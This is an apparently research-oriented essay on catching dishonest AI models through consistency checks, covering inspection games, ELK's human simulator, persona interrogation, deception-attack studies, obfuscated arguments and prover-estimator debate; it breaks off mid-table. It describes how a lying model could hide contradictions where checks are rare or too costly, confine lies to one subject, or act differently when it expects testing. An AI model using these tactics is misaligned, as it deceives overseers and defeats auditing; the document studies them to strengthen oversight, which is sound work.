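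A more careful liar could add £40,000 to every total that includes Hartley, which would make its totals consistent. The linearity test has the same limitation because it establishes only that the answers are close to those from some list of genuine invoices, which may not be the true list. In the accounts, the liar could also replace "No payment of £40,000 left the current account in March" with the opposite claim. If the rest of the false story is also consistent, the model can give a valid proof of consistency, and no encoding will expose the lie.

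The auditor can make such a story harder to maintain by including facts that the model doesn't control. For example, the auditor could add the bank's record of who received each payment to the constraints. If the record lists the director's brother, no complete set of answers can contain the lie and satisfy every constraint. If the constraints are precise enough to encode, even that one conflict would be easy to find.

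## Can a liar keep its contradictions where checks are rare?

Auditors usually check large payments more closely than small ones, and this year's accounts more closely than last year's. A liar that knows this could try to arrange its answers so that any contradiction falls where the auditor seldom looks.

Game theorists study contests like this as inspection games. An inspector with limited resources decides what to inspect, and an inspectee who would gain by breaking a rule decides whether, when and where to break it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion among the applications. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to disarmament problems of the 1960s. One of the main models in that survey concerns data verification, which is close to the auditor's task.

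In the related field of security games, a defender can guard only some targets, and an attacker chooses which one to attack. Air marshals, for example, can't travel on every flight. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes a version in which the defender first sets the probability of guarding each target, and the attacker sees these probabilities before choosing.

The auditor's targets are the places where a contradiction could be, such as pairs of statements. Suppose the liar knows how likely the auditor is to check each target, perhaps from earlier audits, but not which ones it will check this time. If all the targets are equally valuable, the liar does best to choose the one least likely to be checked, as the attacker does in *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules* (2023).

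If an auditor makes *m* checks across *M* places, the probabilities of checking each place add up to *m*, so at least one place has a probability of *m*/*M* or less. Choosing the places uniformly at random gives every place a probability of exactly *m*/*M*, which is the most any plan can guarantee. For 3,000 checks and 49,995,000 pairs, that is 0.006%, or one in 16,665.

Favoring some pairs over others lowers the guarantee. If the auditor uses 2,700 of the checks on the 10% of pairs that look most important, each of the other pairs has only about a 1 in 150,000 chance of being checked. An auditor who treats all pairs equally can also announce this without helping the liar.

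The guarantee is stronger if each check covers several pairs of statements at once. A judge who reads 30 statements together covers 435 pairs, so 3,000 random groups of 30 have a 2.6% chance of including any given pair. That is over 400 times better than checking 3,000 single pairs, as long as the judge can reliably spot a contradiction among 30 statements.

### How large a penalty deters a lie?

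Even a small chance of detection may deter a liar that has a lot to lose. Suppose a lie is worth *v* to the liar if it succeeds and costs *P* if the auditor catches it. If the auditor checks it with probability *p* and the judge is perfect, the liar can expect to gain

(1 − *p*)*v* − *pP*

This is zero or less when *p* is at least *v*/(*v* + *P*). For example, suppose the model could lie in three places, with lies worth 1, 4 and 9.

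| Value of the lie | Check probability needed if *P* = 10 | Check probability needed if *P* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Checks needed per round | 0.85 | 2.20 |

With the larger penalty, the auditor needs less than one check per round on average, so a single random draw can choose the first place 9% of the time, the second 29%, the third 47%, and no place the rest of the time. With the smaller penalty, the auditor needs two checks in most rounds and three in about one round out of five. Turning probabilities into a real plan isn't always this easy. According to *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), researchers often calculate only the probabilities and hope that some allocation of inspectors will produce them.

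Suppose *P* = 1 and the auditor can make only one check per round. If the auditor checks all three places equally often, the largest lie has an expected gain of 5.67. The auditor does better by checking the third place two-thirds of the time, the second place one-third of the time, and the first place never. The two larger lies then each have an expected gain of 2.33. The smallest lie is never caught, but it gains only 1, and checking it would leave fewer checks for the larger lies.

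In von Stengel's model, the penalty is a fixed multiple *b* of what the violation would have gained, so the threshold is 1/(1 + *b*) however valuable the lie. If the auditor can check each pair in the accounts with a probability of one in 16,665, *b* has to be at least 16,664 to deter lying.

Such a severe penalty would be hard to justify because honest models also contradict themselves and would sometimes suffer it too. It is also unclear what counts as a penalty for a language model. A company can retrain or withdraw a model, but this deters lying only if that risk affects the model's choices. A judge's mistakes also limit deterrence. Deterring the lie worth 9 when *P* = 1 requires a 90% chance of detection, and a judge who recognises 80% of contradictions can't provide that in one reading, even if the auditor checks the lie every time.

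### When the liar can count the checks

A liar has an advantage if it can see checks as they happen. Von Stengel generalises a game by Dresher in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. The inspectee can break the rules once and sees each inspection take place.

Suppose the auditor questions the model about the 12 months of the year in turn and can check the answers for six of them. Getting caught costs the liar as much as success would gain it. If the liar can't see which months the auditor checks, each month has a 50% chance of a check, and the expected gain from a lie is zero. If it can see the checks, the solution to the game gives an expected gain of

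C(11, 6) / (C(12, 0) + C(12, 1) + … + C(12, 6)) = 462 / 2,510

or about 18% of the lie's value. The same formula gives the other figures in the last column below.

| Months the auditor can check | Expected gain if checks are hidden | Expected gain if checks are visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 85% |
| 3 | 50% | 55% |
| 6 | 0% | 18% |

A liar that can see the checks gains by waiting, because once the auditor has used all six, it can lie safely in the remaining months. The auditor does better by committing to a randomised schedule in advance, because the liar then obeys the rules as long as any checks remain. But it could still save its lie until after the last check. The auditor should therefore collect all the answers before checking any of them, or at least hide how many checks are left.

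### Why a liar can't put its contradictions anywhere

These games let the liar choose freely where to break the rules. In practice, a useful lie has to concern something people rely on, and such facts are usually connected to many others. A lie about the colour of Hartley's letterhead might contradict nothing else, but it wouldn't hide £40,000. A payment should come with an invoice, a ledger entry and a delivery, so the liar has to lie about these too or contradict itself.

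The contradiction doesn't have to be close to the lie, however. The following model is a simplified illustration of this, not a published result. Suppose the auditor asks whether each of five things exists: a payment to Hartley, an invoice, a ledger entry, a delivery note and a purchase order. None of them does. Seven rules each say that two statements have the same truth value:

- The payment has one rule with each of the invoice, the ledger entry and the delivery note.
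- The purchase order also has one rule with each of these three.
- The purchase order has one rule with an entry in Hartley's own order book.

The auditor has seen the order book, which has no entry for the payment, and the liar can't change the book. The liar must affirm the payment, but it can choose which other answers to falsify.

| Things the liar falsely affirms | Rules broken |
|---|---|
| The payment | 3 |
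| The payment and the invoice | 3 |
| The payment, the invoice, the ledger entry and the delivery note | 3 |
| All of these and the purchase order | 1 |

A rule breaks only when it links a false answer to a true one, so the broken rules form the boundary between the false answers and the true ones. Among the sets of false answers that include the lie and leave out every fixed fact, the liar's best choice is the one with the smallest boundary. This boundary is called a minimum cut, and a computer can find it quickly given all the rules.

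The size of the minimum cut equals the largest number of chains of rules that connect the lie to fixed facts without sharing a rule. So a second record that only confirms Hartley's order book doesn't help the auditor. But a stock count with its own link to the delivery note adds a separate chain, so the liar has to break at least two rules.

The size of the cut greatly affects a random spot-check. Suppose the auditor checks 300 of 10,000 rules.

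| Rules the liar has to break | Chance that the auditor finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 95% |

If the auditor checks some rules more often than others, a liar that knows this will prefer a boundary made of rarely checked rules, even if that boundary contains more rules. The auditor can respond by checking whole chains, because any false story about the payment has to break at least one rule on every chain that connects the payment to a fixed fact. In the example, the auditor can expose the lie with three checks, comparing the payment with the invoice, the invoice with the purchase order, and the purchase order with Hartley's order book. An auditor who can't do this for every payment could pick payments at random, with larger ones more likely to be picked, and trace each one to an outside record.

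Real rules are often weaker than the ones in this model. "If there was a payment, there was an invoice" allows an invoice without a payment, so a false story can sometimes end at the invoice without breaking a rule. The liar can also say that it doesn't know about the purchase order, and the auditor then finds a gap instead of a contradiction.

### When no outside fact is fixed

If the auditor had neither the order book nor the stock count, the liar could falsify all five answers without breaking any rule, so the minimum cut would be zero. The same is true of any set of answers that isn't tied to facts outside the model's control, and no number of consistency checks will expose the lie.

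Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe how training could produce a coherent false story like this. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show after each possible action. Another part of the system, the reporter, answers people's questions about what is really happening. Its developers train it on cases simple enough for people to know the right answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on these:

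- **The direct translator** reports what the system has worked out about the diamond.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and gives that answer.

Suppose a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so skilfully that nobody could tell from the video. The direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator says the diamond is safe. Its answers to further questions will tend to be consistent with this one, because they all describe what the same imagined person would believe. The video can't provide an independent check on those answers, because the thief controls what it shows.

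Christiano and colleagues consider penalising a reporter whose answers form suspicious patterns across different situations. For example, it might report tampering when tampering is obvious but not in an almost identical case where people can't see it. They also give a subtler example, in which repeatedly accessing one part of a computer's memory helps to corrupt the camera. The system knows this but people don't. When that memory is repeatedly accessed, the camera is tampered with in 49% of cases and, independently, the system protects the diamond in 1%, so the diamond looks safe in about half of the cases.

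If a person sees a safe-looking diamond and doesn't know why the memory access matters, they consider tampering and successful protection equally likely explanations. The human simulator's answers reflect this.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Reports tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Reports that the system protected the diamond | 1% | 25% |
| Reports both | 0.5% | less than 1% |
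| Would report both if the two were independent | 0.5% | 6% |

The human simulator almost never reports both explanations, because either one makes the other unnecessary. A checker can't see anything wrong with a single answer, but could notice across many answers that the two explanations rarely appear together. If the checker chooses the situations at random, the reporter also can't predict which other answers it has to match.

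A reporter trained under this penalty could learn to remove the suspicious patterns while still giving false answers. Christiano and colleagues suspect some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They also think cheating could take less computation than honest translation, because it depends mainly on what people would notice and not on everything the system knows. They consider this argument far from conclusive and think some consistency check might still make honesty the easier option.

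A dishonest reporter might predict most of the suspicious patterns with a model only slightly better than a person's, but it would miss any that depend on a trick only the full system can recognize. Whether the penalty favours honesty then depends on how many of the patterns come from such tricks, and on whether the reporter saves enough computation elsewhere to make up for missing them.

The Alignment Research Center, where this work took place, later offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, some proposals used consistency constraints to stop a reporter from inventing answers where people are uncertain. However, some facts, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, may have no connection to any other answer. Avoiding irrelevant questions helps, but where tampering is possible, the video also does not settle many relevant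 facts, including whether anyone tampered with the camera.

Any test that uses inconsistency to tell lies from mistakes can also miss a liar that keeps its story coherent. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) treats a model that is consistently wrong as hallucinating and one that is strategically inconsistent as deceptive. In its example, a deceptive model correctly answers "Intel" to one question but answers "AMD" to a related question that contains a cue. A liar that answered "AMD" both times would look like a model that was mistaken.

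### Can language models keep a false story straight?

Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *PICON* by interrogating models that play a particular person. They took their method from a declassified CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities by asking connected questions, confronting the person with outside facts, and asking for the same story again. An automatic interviewer asked 10 basic questions about things like age and family, then 40 questions that built on earlier answers, then the basic questions again. A judge model compared each answer with all the earlier ones.

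Kim and colleagues tested eight groups of ten such characters and interviewed 63 people about their own lives for comparison. The results for the people and five of the groups follow.

| | Answers that didn't contradict earlier ones | Answers that addressed the question |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 86% |
| DeepPersona | 98% | 62% |
| Nemotron | 97% | 71% |
| Consistent LLM | 96% | 20% |
| Character.ai | 75% | 81% |
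| OpenCharacter | 54% | 11% |

Five of the eight groups contradicted themselves less often than the people did, but every group gave fewer useful answers. Consistent LLM avoided contradictions partly because most of its answers were irrelevant or evasive. A checker who counts only contradictions would reward this, so Kim and colleagues combine the two measures into a single score, and no group scored as well as the people. Some honest people would also have looked suspicious, because at a rate of 6%, an average interview contains about three answers that the judge considers contradictory.

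Some contradictions involved more than two answers. One character named its spouse, later said a person of that name had died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the date on the marriage certificate. As with the statements about Hartley, any two of these answers are compatible.

Further weaknesses appeared when the interviewer repeated the same basic questions in a new conversation, without the earlier answers in view. Between 31% and 92% of the answers matched, depending on the group. This supports questioning separate copies of a model, though a liar with a written story could presumably do better than the weakest groups. The models were also playing assigned characters, so the results may not apply to a model that lies for its own reasons.

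Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, studied deliberate lies, though with models that are now old. They told models to deceive the user consistently and gave them 600 trivia, translation and arithmetic questions. After each false answer, the model did an unrelated task and then got a follow-up question related to its lie.

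OpenAI's o1 gave another false answer to 91% of the follow-up questions, and 75% of those answers were consistent with the original lie, so about 69% of its lies survived one follow-up. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B lied more readily at first but mostly returned to the truth when questioned again, giving false answers to only 7–8% of the follow-ups. At most 59% of those answers were consistent with the first lie, so no more than about 5% of their lies survived one follow-up.

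More capable models may be harder to catch this way. In preliminary tests from 2023, Hofstätter and colleagues found that larger models gave more consistent answers to paraphrased questions and to different scenarios about the same fact. Letting a model do more computation before answering usually raised consistency too, to above 90% for GPT-4. If this trend continues, honest models will contradict themselves less often, so each contradiction will be stronger evidence of a lie. But liars may also get better at avoiding contradictions. Models can also sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, so a liar might be more careful when it expects questioning.

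Researchers can also train a model to confine its falsehoods to one subject. Vaugrante and colleagues trained models on 1,500 questions and answers about geography, history, science, music and films, with misleading answers in only one of the five subjects. Among questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly before the training, it then gave false answers to 65% of those about that subject and 3% of the others. For a smaller version of the model, the figures were 92% and 5%. An auditor who checked only the other four subjects would find little wrong with either model.

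### Errors can move without a liar

Training can also cause a model's contradictions to collect where nobody checks. Suppose a model mistakenly affirms the payment to Hartley but correctly denies that there was an invoice. During training, its developers compare payments with invoices but never invoices with purchase orders. The model can pass this check by withdrawing its claim about the payment or by also affirming the invoice, and the training rewards both equally. If the model affirms the invoice, its answer conflicts with the purchase order, and no check will find that contradiction.

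Repeated training of this kind could extend a false story until the only consistency rules it breaks are ones that nobody checks. The model's answers would then resemble a careful liar's, even if the model never represented any of them as false.

The fruit experiments by Hofstätter and colleagues provide indirect support, because they show that training can concentrate errors in an evaluator's blind spot. But the grader in those experiments rewarded falsehoods, while a missing check only leaves them unpenalised, so the effect may be weaker here.

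Developers can make a lying model less likely to keep its contradictions where checks are rare by drawing new checks from all the rules throughout training instead of reusing a fixed set. They should also keep some kinds of check out of training, so an auditor can use them later to see whether the contradictions have disappeared or only moved.

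## Can a liar keep its contradictions where checking is too expensive?

Drawing checks at random from all the rules only helps if the auditor has enough compute to run whichever check comes up. Some contradictions take so much computation to find that a single check would use up the auditor's whole compute budget, and a liar could try to have only contradictions of this kind.

A liar can keep its contradictions in two cases. The auditor may know that a set of affirmations contains a contradiction but be unable to find it, or may not have enough computing power to tell whether the set contains one.

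Ordinary accounts rarely cause the first problem. Suppose a model lists 10,000 payments, and the final bank balance is £40,000 lower than the list implies. If one entry is wrong, comparing the bank's balance halfway through the list with the balance the list implies shows which half contains the error. Repeating this on the remaining half finds the entry after about 14 comparisons. There is no known equivalent way to keep halving the search when factoring a large number, which means finding the primes that multiply to give it.

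### Knowing there is an error but not where

The usual example comes from *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report on experiments with debate. A dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored, is prime. To support this, the debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. A quick test shows that RSA-2048 isn't prime, so at least one of the two supporting claims is false. But a debater who could reliably say which one, for any X, could use the answers to factor the number.

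The liar has to choose the ranges carefully. A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and if it is the product of two different primes, the other one must be larger than the square root. Take 8,051, which is 83 × 97 and has a square root of about 89.7. With X = 80, an auditor who knows that 8,051 is the product of two different primes can see at once that "no prime factor above 80" is false. To hide the error, the liar should ignore everything above the square root and claim:

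1. No prime from 2 to 80 divides 8,051.
2. No prime from 81 to 89 divides 8,051.

Together, these claims imply that 8,051 is prime. If it were, then by Fermat's little theorem, dividing 2^8,050 by 8,051 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 2,274, which a computer can find with about a dozen squarings. So at least one of the claims must be false, but the remainder doesn't show which.

For a number this small, the auditor can try all 24 primes up to 89. For RSA-2048, the candidates have up to 309 digits. If the liar splits every range in half for 20 rounds, it ends up with 1,048,576 claims, exactly one of them false. An auditor who picks a claim at random has less than a one in a million chance of picking the false one, and each range is still far too large to search.

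The liar may not know where the error is either. It knows that "RSA-2048 is prime" is false, so it is lying if it affirms that. But it could affirm only the million claims about ranges and consider each one almost certainly true. It would then know that at least one of its affirmations is false, but it wouldn't believe that any particular one is false.

Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. They don't expect the factoring example itself to defeat debate, because an honest debater could explain that failing to find the error proves little when factoring is known to be hard.

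### Not knowing whether there is an error

Suppose a model affirms that the smallest prime factor of 8,051 ends in 7. This is false, since that factor is 83. But the last digit of 8,051 doesn't rule it out, because a number ending in 7 times a number ending in 3 ends in 1. For any product of two large primes, the last digit is compatible with all four possible endings of the smaller factor (1, 3, 7 and 9).

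The test for primes wouldn't help with a number the size of RSA-2048 either. The number's digits and the rules of arithmetic together contradict the false claim, but nobody knows a fast way to show this. A model that had multiplied two secret primes could lie about their last digits with little risk, and the auditor would have no reason to be suspicious.

The proof here is short but hard to find, whereas the problem with the pigeonhole contradictions was the length of their proofs. Once someone produces the two factors, one multiplication and two quick primality tests are enough to check the proof.

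Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant behaviour in it that no efficient test of its answers will reveal.

### Obfuscated arguments in debates between people

Barnes and Christiano ran into obfuscated arguments while testing debate with people. Two debaters, one of them defending a wrong answer, argued about a physics problem before a judge who knew less physics. To qualify, judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The debaters broke their answers into smaller claims and moved from claim to claim until they reached one question simple enough for the judge to decide.

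The researchers found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. For example, if a debater made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them, the other side could question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that statement. But the researchers found no remedy for obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had studied, including problems about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. There seemed to be no easier way to find the flaw than to examine every step.

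Honest arguments could look much like dishonest ones. Two honest arguments had around 30 steps each when they were less than half written out. The debaters' confidence in the step they disagreed about most was roughly 100% versus 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

This evidence is informal. Barnes and Christiano give examples but don't report the number of debates or how often the dishonest side won, and they hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws.

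They also describe a general recipe for such arguments, which is easiest to follow in formal logic. Suppose *F* is the false conclusion, and *A*, *B* and *C* are statements that each have a 50% chance of being true. The liar could argue for *F* by claiming "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". It then supports each of these with two further claims:

1. If *B*, then *A*.
2. If claim 1 is true, then *A*.
3. If *C*, then (if *A*, then *F*).
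4. If claim 3 is true, then (if *A*, then *F*).

Claims 1 and 2 imply *A*, and claims 3 and 4 imply "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of the four is false, but which one depends on facts that neither debater knows.

| *A* | *B* | *C* | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | True | 3 |
| True | Either | False | 4 |
| False | True | Either | 1 |
| False | False | Either | 2 |

Each further round of splitting doubles the number of claims and leaves one of them false, so ten rounds produce 1,024 claims. The liar's task is harder in an ordinary debate, because the claims must also sound relevant and be ones an honest debater might make.

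Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a large argument only if we could find its flaws by random descent, which means repeatedly picking a supporting claim at random and examining what supports it. This works if the argument is small enough, or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only when many of its steps are. They had hoped that debaters could show a judge that an enormous argument was trustworthy by guiding the judge through a small part of it. They now think that many important decisions can't be justified by such small or robust arguments.

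### Prover-estimator debate

In doubly-efficient debate, the first model avoids obfuscation by writing out its whole argument, which may be far too long. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025, revised July 2026) instead makes the second model's task easier. The second model, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each step in the argument of the first model, the prover, is to be true, rather than find the false step.

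1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. If these imply a different probability for the whole claim, the prover gains if it named the right direction and loses if it named the wrong one.
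4. The prover chooses a subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 begin again with that one.
5. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. The prover gains if the estimator's probability was wrong in the direction it named.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also receives a small starting reward that is proportional, on average, to the probability the estimator first gave to the prover's answer.

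Suppose the prover claims that a large composite number is prime because none of ten ranges contains a factor. The quick test shows that the number is composite, so the estimator gives the main claim a probability of zero. It then assumes that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so it gives each a 90% probability of being true. These probabilities are consistent with the first one, so comparing them does not help the prover.

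The prover then has to choose a range. If it can't factor the number, it doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it has to guess. If it guesses that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so on average it gains nothing. Guessing that 90% is too high does no better, so the liar loses its advantage.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about a debate with *d* rounds, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors.

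- **Completeness:** if an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, it can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d* + 1), whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness:** for every prover, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to the share of questions it answers correctly, divided by ρ^(*d* + 1), plus a small error η. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

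A prover that answers only 70% of questions correctly can therefore receive little more than 70% of an honest prover's reward. The soundness result holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee that the judge will reach the right verdict on each one. It also assumes the estimator can adapt to a fixed prover, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover.

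By the standards of complexity theory, the estimator needs only modestly more computing power than the prover, but the amount can still be very large. The bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round, which is about a billion when *q* = 10. The bound also grows with 1/η², and η must be smaller than the honest prover's reward, which could be as little as one in 4.2 million for ρ = 4 and ten rounds. A real training system would have to use the idea without meeting the conditions of the proof.

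### Which arguments are stable?

An argument is ρ-stable if small errors in the subclaims can't add up to a much larger error in the conclusion. If some of the correct answers to the subclaims are changed at random, so that each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related to each other.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of all studies found effective. The majority changes only if at least a sixth of all the studies are wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If we reverse a random quarter of the favourable studies, each favourable study is wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ = 4. For arguments like those below, ρ is the number of supporting claims divided by the number that would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion.

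| Argument with 99 subclaims | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 must be true, and all are | 1 of 99 | 99 |
| A majority must be true, and 50 are | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| A majority must be true, and 66 are | 17 of 66 | 3.9 |

Without stability, a dishonest estimator could defeat a true argument. If the conclusion depends on all 99 subclaims being true, the estimator can claim that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This would make the conclusion false, but the estimator's probability for each subclaim is only about one percentage point too low, so the honest prover gains very little by challenging any one of them.

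Stability limits how thinly the estimator can spread its error across subclaims. If its probability for a claim is wrong by *e*, then to stay consistent it must be wrong by at least *e*/ρ about some subclaim, and an honest prover chooses that subclaim. The error may shrink by a factor of ρ in each round, but the reward grows by the same factor, so the estimator can't gain by lying.

The original version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the six researchers, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and corrected the mistake. The old definition limited changes in the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones (its conditional probability), while the new one limits changes in the probability of each subclaim on its own (its marginal probability). The two probabilities can be very different. For example, if a factor lies in one of two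 ranges and nobody knows which, "no factor in the second range" has a marginal probability of 50%, but its conditional probability is zero given that there is no factor in the first.

A single contradictory pair makes the accounts inconsistent, so arguing pair by pair that they are consistent is extremely unstable, with ρ = 49,995,000. Grouping the pairs into a tree of claims doesn't help, because the product of the ρ values across levels is at least as large. A mathematical proof has the same problem when every step must be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require software-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

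*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The second debater wins immediately if it can show that the first debater's argument is too sensitive. Otherwise it chooses a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose the first debater falsely claims that two-thirds of the studies support a conclusion when fewer than half do. It must then have misdescribed at least a quarter of the studies it counts as favourable, so checking one of those at random exposes a lie with probability at least 1/4.

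If each study's status rests on a similar argument, and so on for five levels, a single descent ends at a false claim with probability at least 1/4⁵, or one in 1,024. About 3,070 descents give a 95% chance of finding a false claim. If each claim has 99 subclaims, an exhaustive check would cover about 9.5 billion claims at the lowest level.

This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues show that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses the human judge only as a black box that answers questions. This supports Barnes and Christiano's conclusion about random descent, though with better-chosen probabilities. A substantially better protocol would need to exploit some regularity in how people judge claims.

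### Does this solve the original problem?

Barnes discussed the first version of the protocol with its designers in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary for general readers. She admired the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had originally asked how to tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one that looks the same, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't answer that question.

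Jacob Pfau, a researcher who works on debate, asked whether the result should reassure people, since it suggests that obfuscation threatens only the ability to accept honest arguments. Barnes replied that she had always seen the problem that way, and that the protocol didn't solve her original examples. Irving had already agreed with her general assessment. He added that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem, and that he and his colleagues hoped to run more experiments with people.

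The disagreement is mostly about how often honest arguments are stable. Barnes thinks they might be stable often enough for debate to work, and that the honest debaters in her experiments could perhaps have used more independent lines of evidence. She also finds it plausible that her recipe for obfuscated arguments fails for many claims. But she gives the example of a model that has learned to translate without any translated examples. It may translate a sentence correctly and still have no short, stable argument that would convince a person.

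Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that, under the earlier definition of stability, enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible. But a judge may not be able to tell whether evidence is independent. An invoice, a ledger entry and a delivery note for the payment to Hartley look like three independent pieces of evidence, but the director's brother could have written all of them.

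Another reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes both have similar knowledge and ability, as copies of one model would, and that it wouldn't hold for a much stronger prover. A model that has multiplied two secret primes has this sort of advantage over an auditor's own model. Irving also acknowledged that systematic biases in human judgement could make the process unsafe, however well the debaters play.

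### Giving no credit to claims that cost too much to check

The auditor could instead refuse to count any claim in the model's favour if checking it would take more computation than a set limit. A liar would then gain nothing by making its argument longer or by choosing claims about the factors of large numbers. The rule is easy to apply, and it also covers the case where nobody can tell whether there is a contradiction.

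But it treats true and false claims of the same kind alike. "The smallest factor ends in 3" and "the smallest factor ends in 7" are equally hard to check, so an honest model would get no credit for the true one. Prover-estimator debate has a milder version of this problem, because it rejects unstable arguments even when both models correctly rate the conclusion as true.

The loss is small for factoring, because a model that knows the factors can state them, and the auditor can then check the claim about the last digit with very little computation. The rule therefore encourages an honest model to look for the proof it has that is easiest to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a similar effect in training, where a prover needs only one stable argument and would learn to use it over unstable ones.

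The loss is much greater for knowledge that comes from experience and has no short proof. Barnes and Christiano believe that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they can prove step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time. If people used a capable model mainly for questions like these, the rule would discard many of its most useful answers. For low-stakes questions, accepting some unverified claims may be better than losing all of them.

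The auditor can sometimes test whether a model can support such claims. For example, it can choose two primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of the model which range contains a factor of the product. If the copy can't answer, the model's confident claims about the factors of similar numbers deserve no credit. But the model might recognise planted questions and treat them differently, and in many subjects nobody can write a hard question whose answer is already known.

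Refusing to credit a claim also doesn't mean treating it as a lie, because an honest model with limited computing time will sometimes hold views about hard questions that can't all be right.

### Honest reasoners are inconsistent about hard questions too

A sensible reasoner who can't factor a large product of two unknown primes might give each possible last digit of the smaller prime, 1, 3, 7 and 9, a probability of about 25%. Strictly speaking, these probabilities contradict the number's digits, because arithmetic makes one ending certain and the other three impossible in every possible world. But without factoring the number, the reasoner can't do much better.

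Requiring yes-or-no answers creates an obvious contradiction, as in the preface paradox. The reasoner thinks each of the four endings is probably wrong, so it denies them all, even though one must be right.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for reasoners who have to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before they can prove or refute them. Each probability acts as a price. If a reasoner gives a statement a 25% probability, anyone can buy or sell a ticket for 25p that pays £1 if the statement turns out to be true. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader using a strategy that can be computed quickly can make unlimited profits over time by trading at its prices while risking only a limited loss.

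This removes some kinds of inconsistency but not others. If the prices of the four endings regularly added up to £1.20, a trader could sell one ticket of each kind for every new number, pay out £1 and keep 20p. A reasoner that meets the standard must eventually stop making this mistake. But if its prices are 25p each, a trader can profit only by predicting the last digits better than chance, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for well-chosen numbers.

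Garrabrant and colleagues describe a procedure that meets this standard. Its probabilities may conflict at any finite time and become fully consistent only in the limit. The procedure is also far too slow to use, and the theory doesn't establish how soon a particular inconsistency should disappear, so an auditor can't turn the procedure directly into a test.

Computational limits suggest that an auditor can reasonably expect an honest model to avoid contradictions it could have found with a little computation, such as giving four mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to 120%. A contradiction that would take years of computation to find shows very little about whether the model is lying.

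## Does directed search find what random sampling misses?

Many contradictions are easy to confirm once found, but random checks may never find them. If only one pair of statements in the accounts is contradictory, 5,000 random comparisons have a 0.01% chance of including it. An auditor could instead use a directed search, which checks where contradictions seem likely.

The clearest comparison of the two methods comes from chess. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays better than any human, for contradictions. Even when people can't say exactly how good a difficult position is, they can tell that certain positions are equally good. For example, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and neither side can castle.

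Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Fluri and colleagues counted how often two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Change that shouldn't affect the rating | Positions | Differ by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
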